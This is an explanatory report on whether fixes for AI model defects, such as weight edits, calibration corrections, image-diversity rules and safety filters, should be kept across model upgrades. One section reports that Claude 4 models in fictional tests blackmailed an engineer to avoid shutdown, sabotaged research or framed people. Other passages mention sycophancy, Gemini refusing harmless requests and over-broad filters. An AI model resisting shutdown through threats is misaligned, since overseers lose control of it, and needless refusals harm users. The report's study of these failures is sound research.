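Here kᵀ is k written as a row instead of a column. Practical editing methods add terms to protect other facts, but single numbers are enough to show what happens after an update. Suppose the old layer produces 2 and the correct result is 5, so the edit adds 3. If the new model already produces 5, copying the edit makes it produce 8. If the team recalculates the edit on the new model, the formula gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the edit leaves the model unchanged.

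The same edit is therefore a compensating patch if a team copies it and an enforcing patch if the team recalculates it. For a copied edit, the remaining error is the new model's error minus the old one's, as in the delivery example, so the half-defect rule applies. This assumes that the new model uses the same pattern k for the same subject. If it doesn't, the copied edit may leave the intended answer uncorrected and change the answer to another question whose pattern is similar to k.

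Recalculating the edit avoids the overshoot but doesn't check whether the fact is still true. If the country has held another election since, and the new model learned the result in training, repeating the edit replaces the current prime minister with the previous one. The edit has become an enforcing patch with the wrong condition, like the 60-minute cap on delivery predictions. The new model's answers might then be right about which party won the election but wrong about who is prime minister, because the edit changed only the second.

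An edit can also fade if the developer trains the edited model further instead of replacing it. Text that names the old prime minister can push the answer back, and training on unrelated subjects can shift the pattern k so that it no longer triggers the edit. A team that relies on edits therefore needs to keep a dated list of them and ask the new model the questions they cover before deciding which edits to repeat. For facts that change often, it is simpler to put the current answer in the prompt or let the model look it up.

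### Building the correction into the next model

The developer can instead make the correction part of how it trains each new model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after tests revealed a serious fault in its Claude 4 models. In one test, set in a fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

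The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the average rate of misconduct on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The model still behaved well in these responses, but now it usually explained why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

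In a third set of examples, a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to do anything wrong. About three million tokens of this advice matched the best of the earlier results, which took 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

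Training the model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its test scores but not its results on a separate, broader audit. The model trained to give advice did better on that audit. Anthropic had already used similar dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

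A team should therefore be wary of repeating a correction on a later base model if it works mainly on its own test. The correction may not be harmful in itself, but if the new model still has the underlying problem, repeating the training will produce a good test score without fixing the problem, and the team will wrongly conclude from the four scores that the patch worked. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick that gets a model to ignore its rules.

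Their diagnosis also suggests that a new base model would still need some correction. They think Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and didn't cover situations in which the model acts on its own with tools. In those situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. A new model trained on similar text would probably start with the same tendencies.

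To counter those stories, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AI systems behave well. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. To check whether the effect survived later training, they prepared several versions of a small Claude model, some trained on the documents and some not, and put them all through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

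This is some evidence that a correction can survive when a developer trains the same model further, at least if the later training doesn't work against it. The test was fairly gentle, because the researchers had chosen rewards that encouraged harmless behaviour. It doesn't show that a correction would survive the replacement of the base model. Anthropic doesn't rely on that, and has applied these methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so it carries over the method rather than a change in weights. Kutasov and colleagues say that they lack systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models grow, and that the methods may need to change.

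It may also become harder to tell whether a newer model still needs this correction. The researchers deliberately used models whose original training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Later models' training data may include descriptions of the test, and those models might behave well because they recognise it. A low blackmail rate without corrective training would then be weak evidence that the fault has gone.

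Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, gave a more pessimistic summary of Anthropic's experience. It reported that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalised better than the obvious one but did not show that any method was guaranteed to generalise well.

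Lindsey's observation is about how far a correction spreads within one model, so it doesn't show that old corrections harm new models. If anything, a correction that affects only a narrow set of situations is less likely to do damage elsewhere. The greater danger is that people will use the new model in situations the old training never covered, as happened when Claude 4 began to work with tools after mostly chat-based safety training.

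## Do output filters and bias corrections carry the same risk?

Some patches act on a model's requests or answers and leave its weights and standing instructions unchanged. A patch that shifts every answer, for example by lowering all of a model's confidence scores, is a compensating patch and can overshoot once the model improves. A filter that checks each answer against a rule acts only on the answers that fail, so it can't overshoot in this way. But it can raise false alarms, and may keep raising them at the same rate after the model improves.

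### Confidence scores

Suppose a clinic lets a model sort X-rays but sends any result with less than 80% confidence to a doctor. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling worked surprisingly well.

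A classifier gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T, the temperature:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the value that fits best on a set of examples with known answers. On a test with 100 kinds of image, this reduced one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

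When there are only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Suppose the old model's confidence is 98.8%, or odds of 81 to 1, on X-rays that it gets right 90% of the time. The correction lowers the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, which matches the model's accuracy. The developer then retrains the model, and its confidence on such X-rays is now 90% without the correction. If the clinic keeps the old temperature, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the clinic would send all these X-rays to a doctor unnecessarily. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because temperature scaling never changes which answer ranks first.

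The table shows what happens to X-rays on which the right figure is 90%, depending on how the new model behaves.

| New model | Confidence without correction | Confidence with the old temperature |
|---|---|---|
| As overconfident as before (needs T = 2) | 98.8% | 90.0% |
| Less overconfident (needs T = 1.5) | 96.4% | 83.9% |
| Calibrated (needs T = 1) | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Underconfident (needs T = 0.8) | 85.3% | 70.7% |

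In the second row, the corrected and uncorrected figures are about equally wrong, so the half-defect rule roughly applies here too.

The history of image classifiers is a poor guide to which row a new model will fall into. Guo and colleagues contrasted the overconfident networks of 2017 with the well-calibrated ones in a 2005 study. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, then found that the newest classifiers were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that current models were underconfident on ordinary images. A temperature fitted to an overconfident model would make these models even more underconfident. Fitting a new temperature worked well, reducing the gap for a model called ConvNeXt from 9.4 points to 1.6.

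Calibration doesn't follow a steady trend across generations of language models either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst-calibrated model it tested, worse than Google's previous generation. Developers could publish calibration figures with each release, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the reports on major models since GPT-4 and found none that measured how well confidence matched correctness.

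Two equally accurate models can need very different temperatures. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026) trained small text classifiers in 25 rounds, adding newly labelled examples in each round. One version continued from its previous weights each time, while the other restarted from the original weights and trained on all the examples collected so far. The first needed an average temperature of 2.29 and the second 0.97, which is almost no correction. The researchers did not swap the temperatures, but with two possible answers, the first model's temperature would lower the second model's confidence from 90% to 72%.

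*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) swapped calibration corrections between a Llama model and a Qwen model. On a harder set of mathematics problems, each model's correction improved the other's calibration. On an easier set, Llama's correction made little difference to Qwen's calibration, but Qwen's made Llama's substantially worse. Two models from different developers probably differ more than two versions of one model, so this swap is closer to a worst case than to a typical update.

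### Marks from successive versions

A study of essay marking is closer to the delivery example, in which a company subtracted 10 minutes from every prediction. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nearly all the models gave lower marks on average than the human markers. A school could correct for this by adding the model's average shortfall to every mark.

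The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows each model's average error compared with the human marks, and the error that would remain if the school applied the older model's correction to the newer model. The last column follows from the shift between versions that Sunkavalli measured.

| Update | Old model | New model | New model with old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
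| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |

The old correction would do harm in two of the five updates. Amazon's Nova lost most of its strictness, so the correction would make it far too generous. Llama went from slightly generous to slightly strict, and the correction would make it stricter still. Sonnet 4.5's error shrank by just under half, so the old correction would still help a little. In the last two rows, the new model was stricter than the old one, so the correction would be useful but too small.

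This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary model update can make a fixed correction harmful, but often doesn't. The human marks are an imperfect standard because they came from practice websites that gave each essay one set of scores. This doesn't affect the measured shifts between versions, but it could change which side of the half-defect line a model falls on.

Sunkavalli also tested working out a new correction after a model change. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make a class appear to have dropped by 133 points, but a new correction based on 100 essays removed almost all of this false drop. Individual marks remained unreliable, though. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

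A new correction also can't repair every kind of change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three models score proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in giving higher scores, which a new offset can largely correct on average. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different, specific justification for each. Adjusting the scores can't recover the differences between those proposals. If a new version instead ranks the proposals in a different order, Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring the old ones.

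### When a fresh correction does harm

Refitting a correction can add errors even if the model hasn't changed. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. Each day, Liu fitted a new correction to the previous six hours of data. This made calibration worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the training run. In a comparison across 36 cases, using six hours of data made calibration worse in 13 to 17, while using 12 hours did so in only three to five. Using 24 hours made calibration worse in more cases than using 12.

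The main problem with the six-hour windows seems to be that six hours, often late in the evening, did not represent the next day well. A lack of data was not the main problem, because each window contained at least 620,000 advertisements, and a sparse sample spread over 12 hours worked nearly as well as all the data from those hours.

A single correction can also be wrong for a model whose errors run in opposite directions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model that was overconfident on questions with 11 or more options and slightly underconfident on those with three to five. Using one temperature for all questions raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.3 points to 17.3. Fitting a separate temperature to each type of question worked much better.

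Some corrections carry over well. *Pinocchio* (2026) is a separate program that estimates how likely another model's answer is to be right. Its average score was 0.814 on 13 models it had not trained on, including GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. It scored 0.862 on familiar models, and guessing would score 0.5. But the score measures only how well the program ranks right answers above wrong ones. Halving every estimate would leave the score unchanged, so it does not show that answers given a 90% estimate are still right 90% of the time.

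A correction can even do less harm on newer models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a method for getting better confidence figures from models that grade other models' work. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method reduced calibration error by 4.2 points but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reduced calibration error by only 1.8 points, but accuracy fell by just 0.3 points.

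### Diversity in generated images

Image generators can show too narrow a range of people, for example by drawing nearly all firefighters as men. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a correction for this in DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the system applied it when a request such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction.

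OpenAI did not explain how the correction worked, but its design would determine its effect on a retrained model. Suppose a model draws women in 20% of its pictures of firefighters, and its developer wants 50%. The developer could add the word "woman" to three-eighths of the requests, which gives 50%. If a retrained model draws women half the time without the correction, the same rule raises the share to 69%. The developer could instead add either "man" or "woman" to every request, with equal probability. That gives 50% with both models, so it is an enforcing patch.

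At least one cause of the original bias changed upstream. OpenAI had removed graphic and explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data, and *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this sometimes made models draw fewer women, which needed its own correction. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that loosening these filters for the next model reduced the bias. If the developer had tuned a fixed push towards drawing women to the older model, it would have been too strong for the new one, though OpenAI published no test of this.

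The best-known failure of a diversity correction happened because the correction was too broad from the start, not because a later fix to the model made it unnecessary. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the images were historically inaccurate or offensive. Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), says that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". It doesn't mention any retraining of Imagen 2, the underlying image model.

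DALL·E 2's condition could have allowed the same mistake. A request for "the signers of the Declaration of Independence" specifies neither race nor gender, but the signers were all white men. Even choosing between "man" and "woman" with equal probability would give wrong results for this request.

Raghavan also described a second fault, in which Gemini became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests. This resembles the overshoot that repeated corrective training can cause, but Raghavan did not say why it happened. Neither Google's account nor OpenAI's covers the companies' current image models, so we can't tell from them whether those models still need a correction or how any correction works.

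### False alarms from safety filters

A safety filter blocks requests or answers that it classifies as dangerous. Claude Fable 5 has filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and when one triggers, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, so it is not a false-refusal rate. It is also an average over all users, and a biology student would have triggered the filters far more often than a novelist.

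Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with a deliberately broad filter that blocked almost all biology requests, so that people could use the model for other subjects while researchers refined the filter. The researchers then rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the filter on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then went to the weaker model.

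If the new filter catches everything the old one rightly caught, at least 85% of the old filter's biology interventions in these tests were unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't give a rate of missed cases, saying only that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for dangerous content. As with Gemini's correction, the old filter was too broad from the beginning, and Fable 5 had not changed.

Anthropic also adjusted its filters for Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the model answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in that field. SecurityWeek reports that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, which is separate from the 85% change measured on a single model.

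These decisions depended on what each model could help somebody do, not how often it made mistakes. A better model no longer needs a prompt line about counting letters, but it may need a stricter biology filter, because it can give more useful help to somebody developing a weapon. Retraining can therefore make filters like this more necessary.

A model update can also affect how well a filter works. A filter that reads only the user's request will raise the same false alarms with any model, as long as users keep asking for the same things. One that reads the model's answers may behave differently if the new model writes in another style. Opus 5's cybersecurity filter starts with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes often worked on other models, but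 that all five failed on one Llama model in a test of truthfulness, so a team must test any such detector again on the next model.

### Keeping a filter that rarely triggers

Suppose a retrained model refuses nearly all dangerous requests by itself, and removing the filter makes no difference in tests. The filter is then redundant by the definition used for other patches, but engineers often add a second safeguard because they expect the first to fail occasionally. If the model wrongly answers one in 100 dangerous requests and the filter misses one in ten of those answers, only one in 1,000 dangerous requests gets an answer.

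That calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently. A request that hides its purpose well may get past both, so the real benefit could be smaller. A test may also be too small to show the benefit. If 1,000 dangerous test requests produce no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That uncertainty hardly matters when the failure is a wrong date in an essay, but it is a strong reason to keep the filter when the failure is help with a biological weapon. Anthropic justifies the filter's broad first version by saying that misuse could be catastrophic.

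The case against keeping the filter is that it also blocks harmless answers to legitimate users. The invented figures below are for one million requests and assume the filter catches 90% of dangerous answers and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers without the filter | 100 | 10 |
| Dangerous answers caught | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless answers blocked | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
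| False alarms per catch | about 56 | about 556 |

False alarms greatly outnumber catches even on the old model, because dangerous answers are rare. On the new model, the filter does more good than harm only if preventing one dangerous answer outweighs 556 false alarms. That is easy to accept if the answer could help kill thousands of people, but hard to accept if the filter only keeps swear words out of a shop's replies to customers.

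The false alarms also fall mostly on particular groups, such as doctors and vaccine researchers, who ask many questions that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". This could delay new treatments, a harm that a count of blocked requests doesn't measure.

A developer can reduce these harms without removing the filter. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it, at least if the weaker model's answer is good enough. Narrower rules cause fewer false alarms, as they did for Fable 5. Anthropic also lets verified life-science professionals use some of its models with more permissive safeguards.

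## How can a team tell which patches to keep and which to remove?

Programmers can make a workaround easier to remove in several ways. For example, suppose the calendar application's time library is called timelib, the bug that makes times an hour early is number 4127 in timelib's bug tracker, and the maintainers fixed it in version 2.4.

A version check applies the workaround only to versions with the bug:

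```python
if Version(timelib.__version__) < Version("2.4"):
    t += timedelta(hours=1)
```

The programmer can write this only once they know which version contains the fix. A behaviour check doesn't need that information. It gives the library a question with a known answer and corrects the time only if the library gets it wrong:

```python
if timelib.parse("15:00").hour == 14:
    t += timedelta(hours=1)
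```

However, a behaviour check covers only the case it tests. If the maintainers fixed winter times first, a check with a winter date would switch off the workaround for summer times too, before those were fixed.

A comment that names the bug tells later programmers why the code exists and when it can go:

```python
# Works around timelib bug 4127 (times an hour early).
# Remove when we no longer support timelib < 2.4.
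```

Finally, an expiry test passes as long as the bug exists and fails when it disappears:

```python
def test_bug_4127_still_present():
    assert timelib.parse("15:00").hour == 14
```

Teams usually run their tests before they release an upgrade, so they would notice the failure before any user saw a 15:00 meeting listed at 16:00. The test covers only the installed version of the library, so an application that supports several versions still needs one of the other checks.

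Chromium's *gpu driver bug list* uses version checks on a large scale. Chromium is the open-source browser underneath Google's Chrome, and the list contains workarounds for faulty graphics drivers, the programs that let an operating system use a graphics chip. Entry 131 deals with a crash in Mesa, a set of drivers for Linux. It gives the number of the bug report and this limit:

```json
"driver_vendor": "Mesa",
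"driver_version": {"op": "<", "value": "10.6"}
```

The workaround therefore stops applying on Mesa 10.6 and later. Other entries will be harder to remove. Entry 31 applies to every Android device and cites 15 bug reports, which a developer would have to look into before deleting it. Entry 206 switches off a feature "until cc shaders are updated", a condition that a person has to check because the program can't. Entry 19 covers some old Qualcomm chips, and its description includes the words "original problem unclear".

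The list also shows why trying a feature is better than asking whether it works. According to entry 139, Mesa drivers before version 11.1 could wrongly report support for a certain image format. A program that relied on that report would have used the format even when the driver didn't support it.

### Comments that wait for a fix

"Self-admitted technical debt" is researchers' term for a shortcut that a programmer acknowledges in a comment. *Wait For It* (Maipradit, Treude and colleagues, 2019) defines a type called "on-hold" debt, in which the comment names something the programmer is waiting for. Its example comes from Apache Camel, a program that connects other programs. A comment marks copied code that can be removed if the developers of the Spring library fix a particular bug.

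They also read 335 code changes that an earlier study had listed as removing self-admitted debt of any kind. Of the 286 genuine cases, 58% did not fix the acknowledged problem, and developers often deleted the comment along with the code around it. A workaround's removal is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked whether it was still needed.

In a follow-up, *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly developers act once the problem they were waiting on is resolved. They found 1,530 comments in ten Java projects that cited an entry in a bug tracker, and judged 133 of them to be on hold. Developers had removed 93 of the 133, but only 30 of these after the cited problem was resolved. About 53% of removals came on the same day as the fix, and 13% came over a year later. These percentages apparently refer to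 the 30, which would make them 16 and four comments.

Of the 40 comments still in the code, ten marked code that was on hold for something that had already happened. The real share of forgotten workarounds may be higher, because the search mostly covered entries in each project's own tracker, where developers are more likely to notice a fix than in somebody else's library. Maipradit and colleagues suggest a tool that finds such comments and checks whether the wait is over. Their classifier found 70% of the on-hold comments, and 79% of the comments it flagged were in fact on-hold comments.

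*Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (Minn, Tun and colleagues, 2026) studied Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions for packaging a program with everything it needs to run. These files often include workarounds because they combine software from many sources. The researchers started with 151,295 projects on Docker Hub, a public collection of such packages, and matched some of them to 2,962 code repositories with Dockerfiles. In 393 of these repositories, they found 1,316 comments containing words such as "TODO", "HACK" or "WORKAROUND". Two experienced programmers labelled the comments by hand.

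Their analysis of how long the debts lasted covers 870 comments, including 252 about bugs in external systems. Developers had removed only 99 of those 252 by the end of the study. Minn and colleagues also examined why developers could remove a comment, in the 165 cases where they changed a related file at the same time:

| What made the removal possible | Removals |
|---|---|
| Upstream progress, such as a new version or a bug fix | 55 |
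| Reorganisation of the project's own code | 80 |
| Completion of a missing feature | 30 |

Upstream progress therefore accounts for a third of these removals, and probably more, because the 80 reorganisations include upgrades to a newer operating system that supplied a missing package, which is also a kind of upstream fix. The table leaves out removals where only the Dockerfile changed. Minn and colleagues advise developers to link to the upstream bug report in the comment. They also suggest that tools like Dependabot, which watch for new library versions, could track workarounds that are needed only until a new version is released.

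### Which of these devices work for models?

A program can check a model's name, as Claude Code does when it provides its to-do list tools only for certain older models. A library's maintainers can say that version 2.4 fixes bug 4127, but a model's version number doesn't guarantee that an unwanted behavior is gone, so a team has to test a new model before it can add the name check. Even then, checking the name may not be enough, since OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic without renaming it.

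A team can also keep using a specific version of a model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, a guide for coding assistants, tells them not to change the model if the team may be keeping its version on purpose, for example as a baseline for tests. Keeping the old version gives the team time to test its patches, but only until that version's shutdown date.

Checking behaviour while the product is running is less practical. The time library gives the same answer every time, but a model that fails on 5% of requests would pass ten checks in a row about 60% of the time. Each check also costs a request. It makes more sense to test the model before an upgrade, and to write the expiry test for a failure rate rather than a single answer:

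```python
failures = run_without_patch(model, cases)  # 500 saved requests
assert len(failures) / len(cases) > 0.02    # if not, review the patch
```

The limit of 2% could come from the break-even calculation for that patch. If the patch is in code, it can also count how often it acts:

```python
if not is_valid(answer):
    log("date patch acted")
    answer = repair(answer)
```

If a patch counts how often it is triggered and the count falls after an update, the defect has probably become rarer. The team learns this without removing the patch, but somebody has to read a sample of the cases because the count includes false alarms. A team can't get such a count for a line in a prompt, because a good answer doesn't show whether the model would have made the mistake without the line.

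Comments are still useful, but a note inside the prompt would go to the model with everything else. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends treating prompts as application code, with a version history, reviews and tests for every change. A team can then record the reason for each line next to it:

```python
{"text": "Ask before deleting any file.",
 "defect": "Deleted a user's notes during a clean-up",
 "model": "old-model-1",
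 "test": "deletion_cases.jsonl"}
```

### A routine for model upgrades

With such records, a team can review its patches in five steps:

1. When adding a patch, save requests that trigger the defect and ordinary requests that the patch might spoil. Test both sets with and without the patch.
2. Before the old model shuts down, check that its results are complete.
3. Test the new model with all the patches and with none.
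4. Starting from the full set, remove one patch at a time.
5. Remove all the apparently unnecessary patches together and test again.

The first three steps give the four scores for the whole set of patches, and the fourth step shows which patches matter, as in Anthropic's experiments with its harness. Everything else should stay the same during these tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends starting with the old model's reasoning setting and then trying one level lower. A team that changed this setting and removed a patch at the same time could not tell which had affected the score.

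An upgrade can change where a patch appears in the prompt. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI places text from one of its standard instruction fields after the user's input. An instruction's position can affect how well a model follows it, so the tests should send requests exactly as the product does.

Small differences in scores may be due to chance. Suppose removing a line fixes 15 of 500 test tasks and breaks five, a gain of two percentage points. If the line had no effect, a split at least this uneven among 20 changed results would happen about 4% of the time. That is fairly good evidence about a single line. But a team that tests 25 lines that have no effect should expect about one such result by chance, so it should retest the lines with the most striking results on new tasks.

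Patches also affect each other. The table gives invented scores for two pairs of patches.

| Pair of patches | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for dates in a set format; B reformats dates afterwards | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A makes the model save a plan; B makes it reread the plan | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

The date patches overlap. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so both look redundant, but removing both lowers it by ten points. The planning patches depend on each other, so a team that tried them one at a time would conclude that neither works. Chromium's list has a real example of such dependence in entry 214, where a comment reads "mysteriously, the first workaround won't work without the second".

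Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten patches have 1,024 combinations. A faster method is to remove patches one at a time, restoring a patch only if the score drops. With the date patches, the team would remove A, find that removing B as well lowers the score, and keep B. This takes only ten tests for ten patches, but the result depends on the order of removal. It makes sense to start with compensating patches, since they are the most likely to do harm. The team should also compare the final version with the original, because it may not notice a half-point loss from each removal, but ten of them would lower the score by five points.

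### Starting again or trimming

OpenAI's advice on old prompts has varied. *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* recommends first testing existing prompts unchanged. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises starting with the smallest prompt that "preserves the product contract", meaning what the product has to do, and then adjusting it against typical examples. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and repeating the same tests.

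The GPT-5.5 upgrade guide for coding assistants is more cautious than the main GPT-5.5 guide. It recommends the smallest necessary edits to the prompt and warns against a broad clean-up. That is reasonable for a quick switch that shouldn't disturb a working product, but it will leave most old patches in place. OpenAI doesn't report comparing the two approaches.

Starting again and trimming both depend on the tests, so the instructions most at risk are those that no test covers. Suppose a travel company's prompt forbids the model to promise refunds, but none of the company's tests involve refunds. If the company starts with an empty prompt, it will probably never add the line back, because no test fails without it. If it trims the old prompt, it may delete the line because doing so doesn't change the score. Trimming is safer only if the team won't delete a line that no test covers.

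The two methods also lead to different mistakes with groups of patches. Someone who adds one line at a time to an empty prompt can miss the planning patches, which work only as a pair, while someone who removes one line at a time from the full prompt can wrongly dismiss both date patches.

With good records, a team can start with the product's requirements, such as the refund rule, and add a patch only if the new model fails that patch's test. If a patch has no test, the team can write one or keep the patch for now. This way, the team avoids carrying over every old instruction without having to rediscover every old fault through complaints.

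### Tools that review old instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tools that do part of this work. Anthropic promoted "claude doctor" when it announced its 80% cut to Claude Code's system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026), the tool finds unused skills and plugins and shows how much context they use. It also looks for duplicates in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions for Claude, and suggests deleting text that Claude could work out from the code. It asks for confirmation before changing anything. In September, *Claude Code v2.1.261 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) described a new command, /skill-doctor, that also shows unused skills and the context they use.

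These checks are better at finding waste than harm. The model usually still follows a harmful instruction, so it won't appear in a list of unused skills. And a skill may be unused because it covers an emergency that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic doesn't report how much the tool changes the quality of users' results. Its finding of "no measurable loss" came from tests of its own shortened prompt, not from projects the tool had cleaned up.

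OpenAI's tool is a skill for coding assistants that moves a project to a new model. For GPT-5.5, the assistant follows the cautious upgrade guide. It finds each place where the project uses a model, and the prompt used there. It then either changes only the model's name, edits the prompt lightly as well, or reports that the upgrade needs changes outside its scope. The assistant is supposed to check that any instructions it adds are "doing real work", but the guide doesn't require the same check for old ones.

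OpenAI reports no test of whether projects work better after using the skill. The guide lets teams check the result with existing tests or "realistic spot checks". OpenAI's *Upgrade your API integration* sets a higher standard, telling teams to build evaluations they can run after every change. The tool can find and edit a team's prompts, but the team still has to show that a patch is no longer necessary.

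### How many clean tests are enough?

A handful of spot checks can reveal a common defect but not a rare one. If a defect occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The table gives the exact limits, rounded.

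| Trials without a failure | Defect rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A team that wants to rule out a defect rate above 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean trials. If one of those trials fails, the team can only rule out rates above about 1.6 in 1,000. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail at least once in about a quarter of 3,000-trial tests.

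The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Sending 100 requests 30 times each gives 3,000 answers, but if the defect depends on the request, they provide little more evidence than 100 trials, and the limit would be nearer 3% than 0.1%. A team can save effort if it knows which requests trigger the defect. If 1% of users' requests involve deleting files, 3,000 clean trials on varied requests of that type would put the limit for wrongful deletions at about 1 in 100,000 of all requests.

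The rule favours keeping patches for rare, severe defects. Suppose a company's product handles a million requests a year and a prompt line costs $200 a year in tokens. Even if 3,000 trials without the line show no failures, the defect could cause up to 1,000 failures a year. If each failure is a badly formatted date that costs five cents to correct, the company would lose at most $50 a year, less than the line costs, so it can remove the line. The possible loss rises to $5 million a year if each failure deletes a customer's records and costs $5,000.

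If the line always prevents the deletion and does no other harm, it is worth its $200 cost even if the defect occurs only once in 25 million requests. Showing that the defect is rarer than that would take about 75 million trials without a failure, so no practical test could justify removing the line.

The calculation changes if the line has side effects. If it makes the model ask for unnecessary confirmation in 1% of requests, users will face 10,000 interruptions a year. At 50 cents each, these cost $5,000, as much as one deletion. A test of 300 trials will probably reveal a side effect this common, but even 3,000 trials may not reveal the line's benefit. A team that counts only what it sees in its tests will therefore be too ready to remove such patches.

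The team also needs to know that the patch would work when the rare failure occurs. This is hard to test for a prompt line, because the model may almost never attempt the deletion. A block in the harness is easier to test, because an engineer can send it a deletion command directly and see whether it stops it. Similarly, a team can test an output filter with hand-written dangerous answers, even if the new model never produces one.
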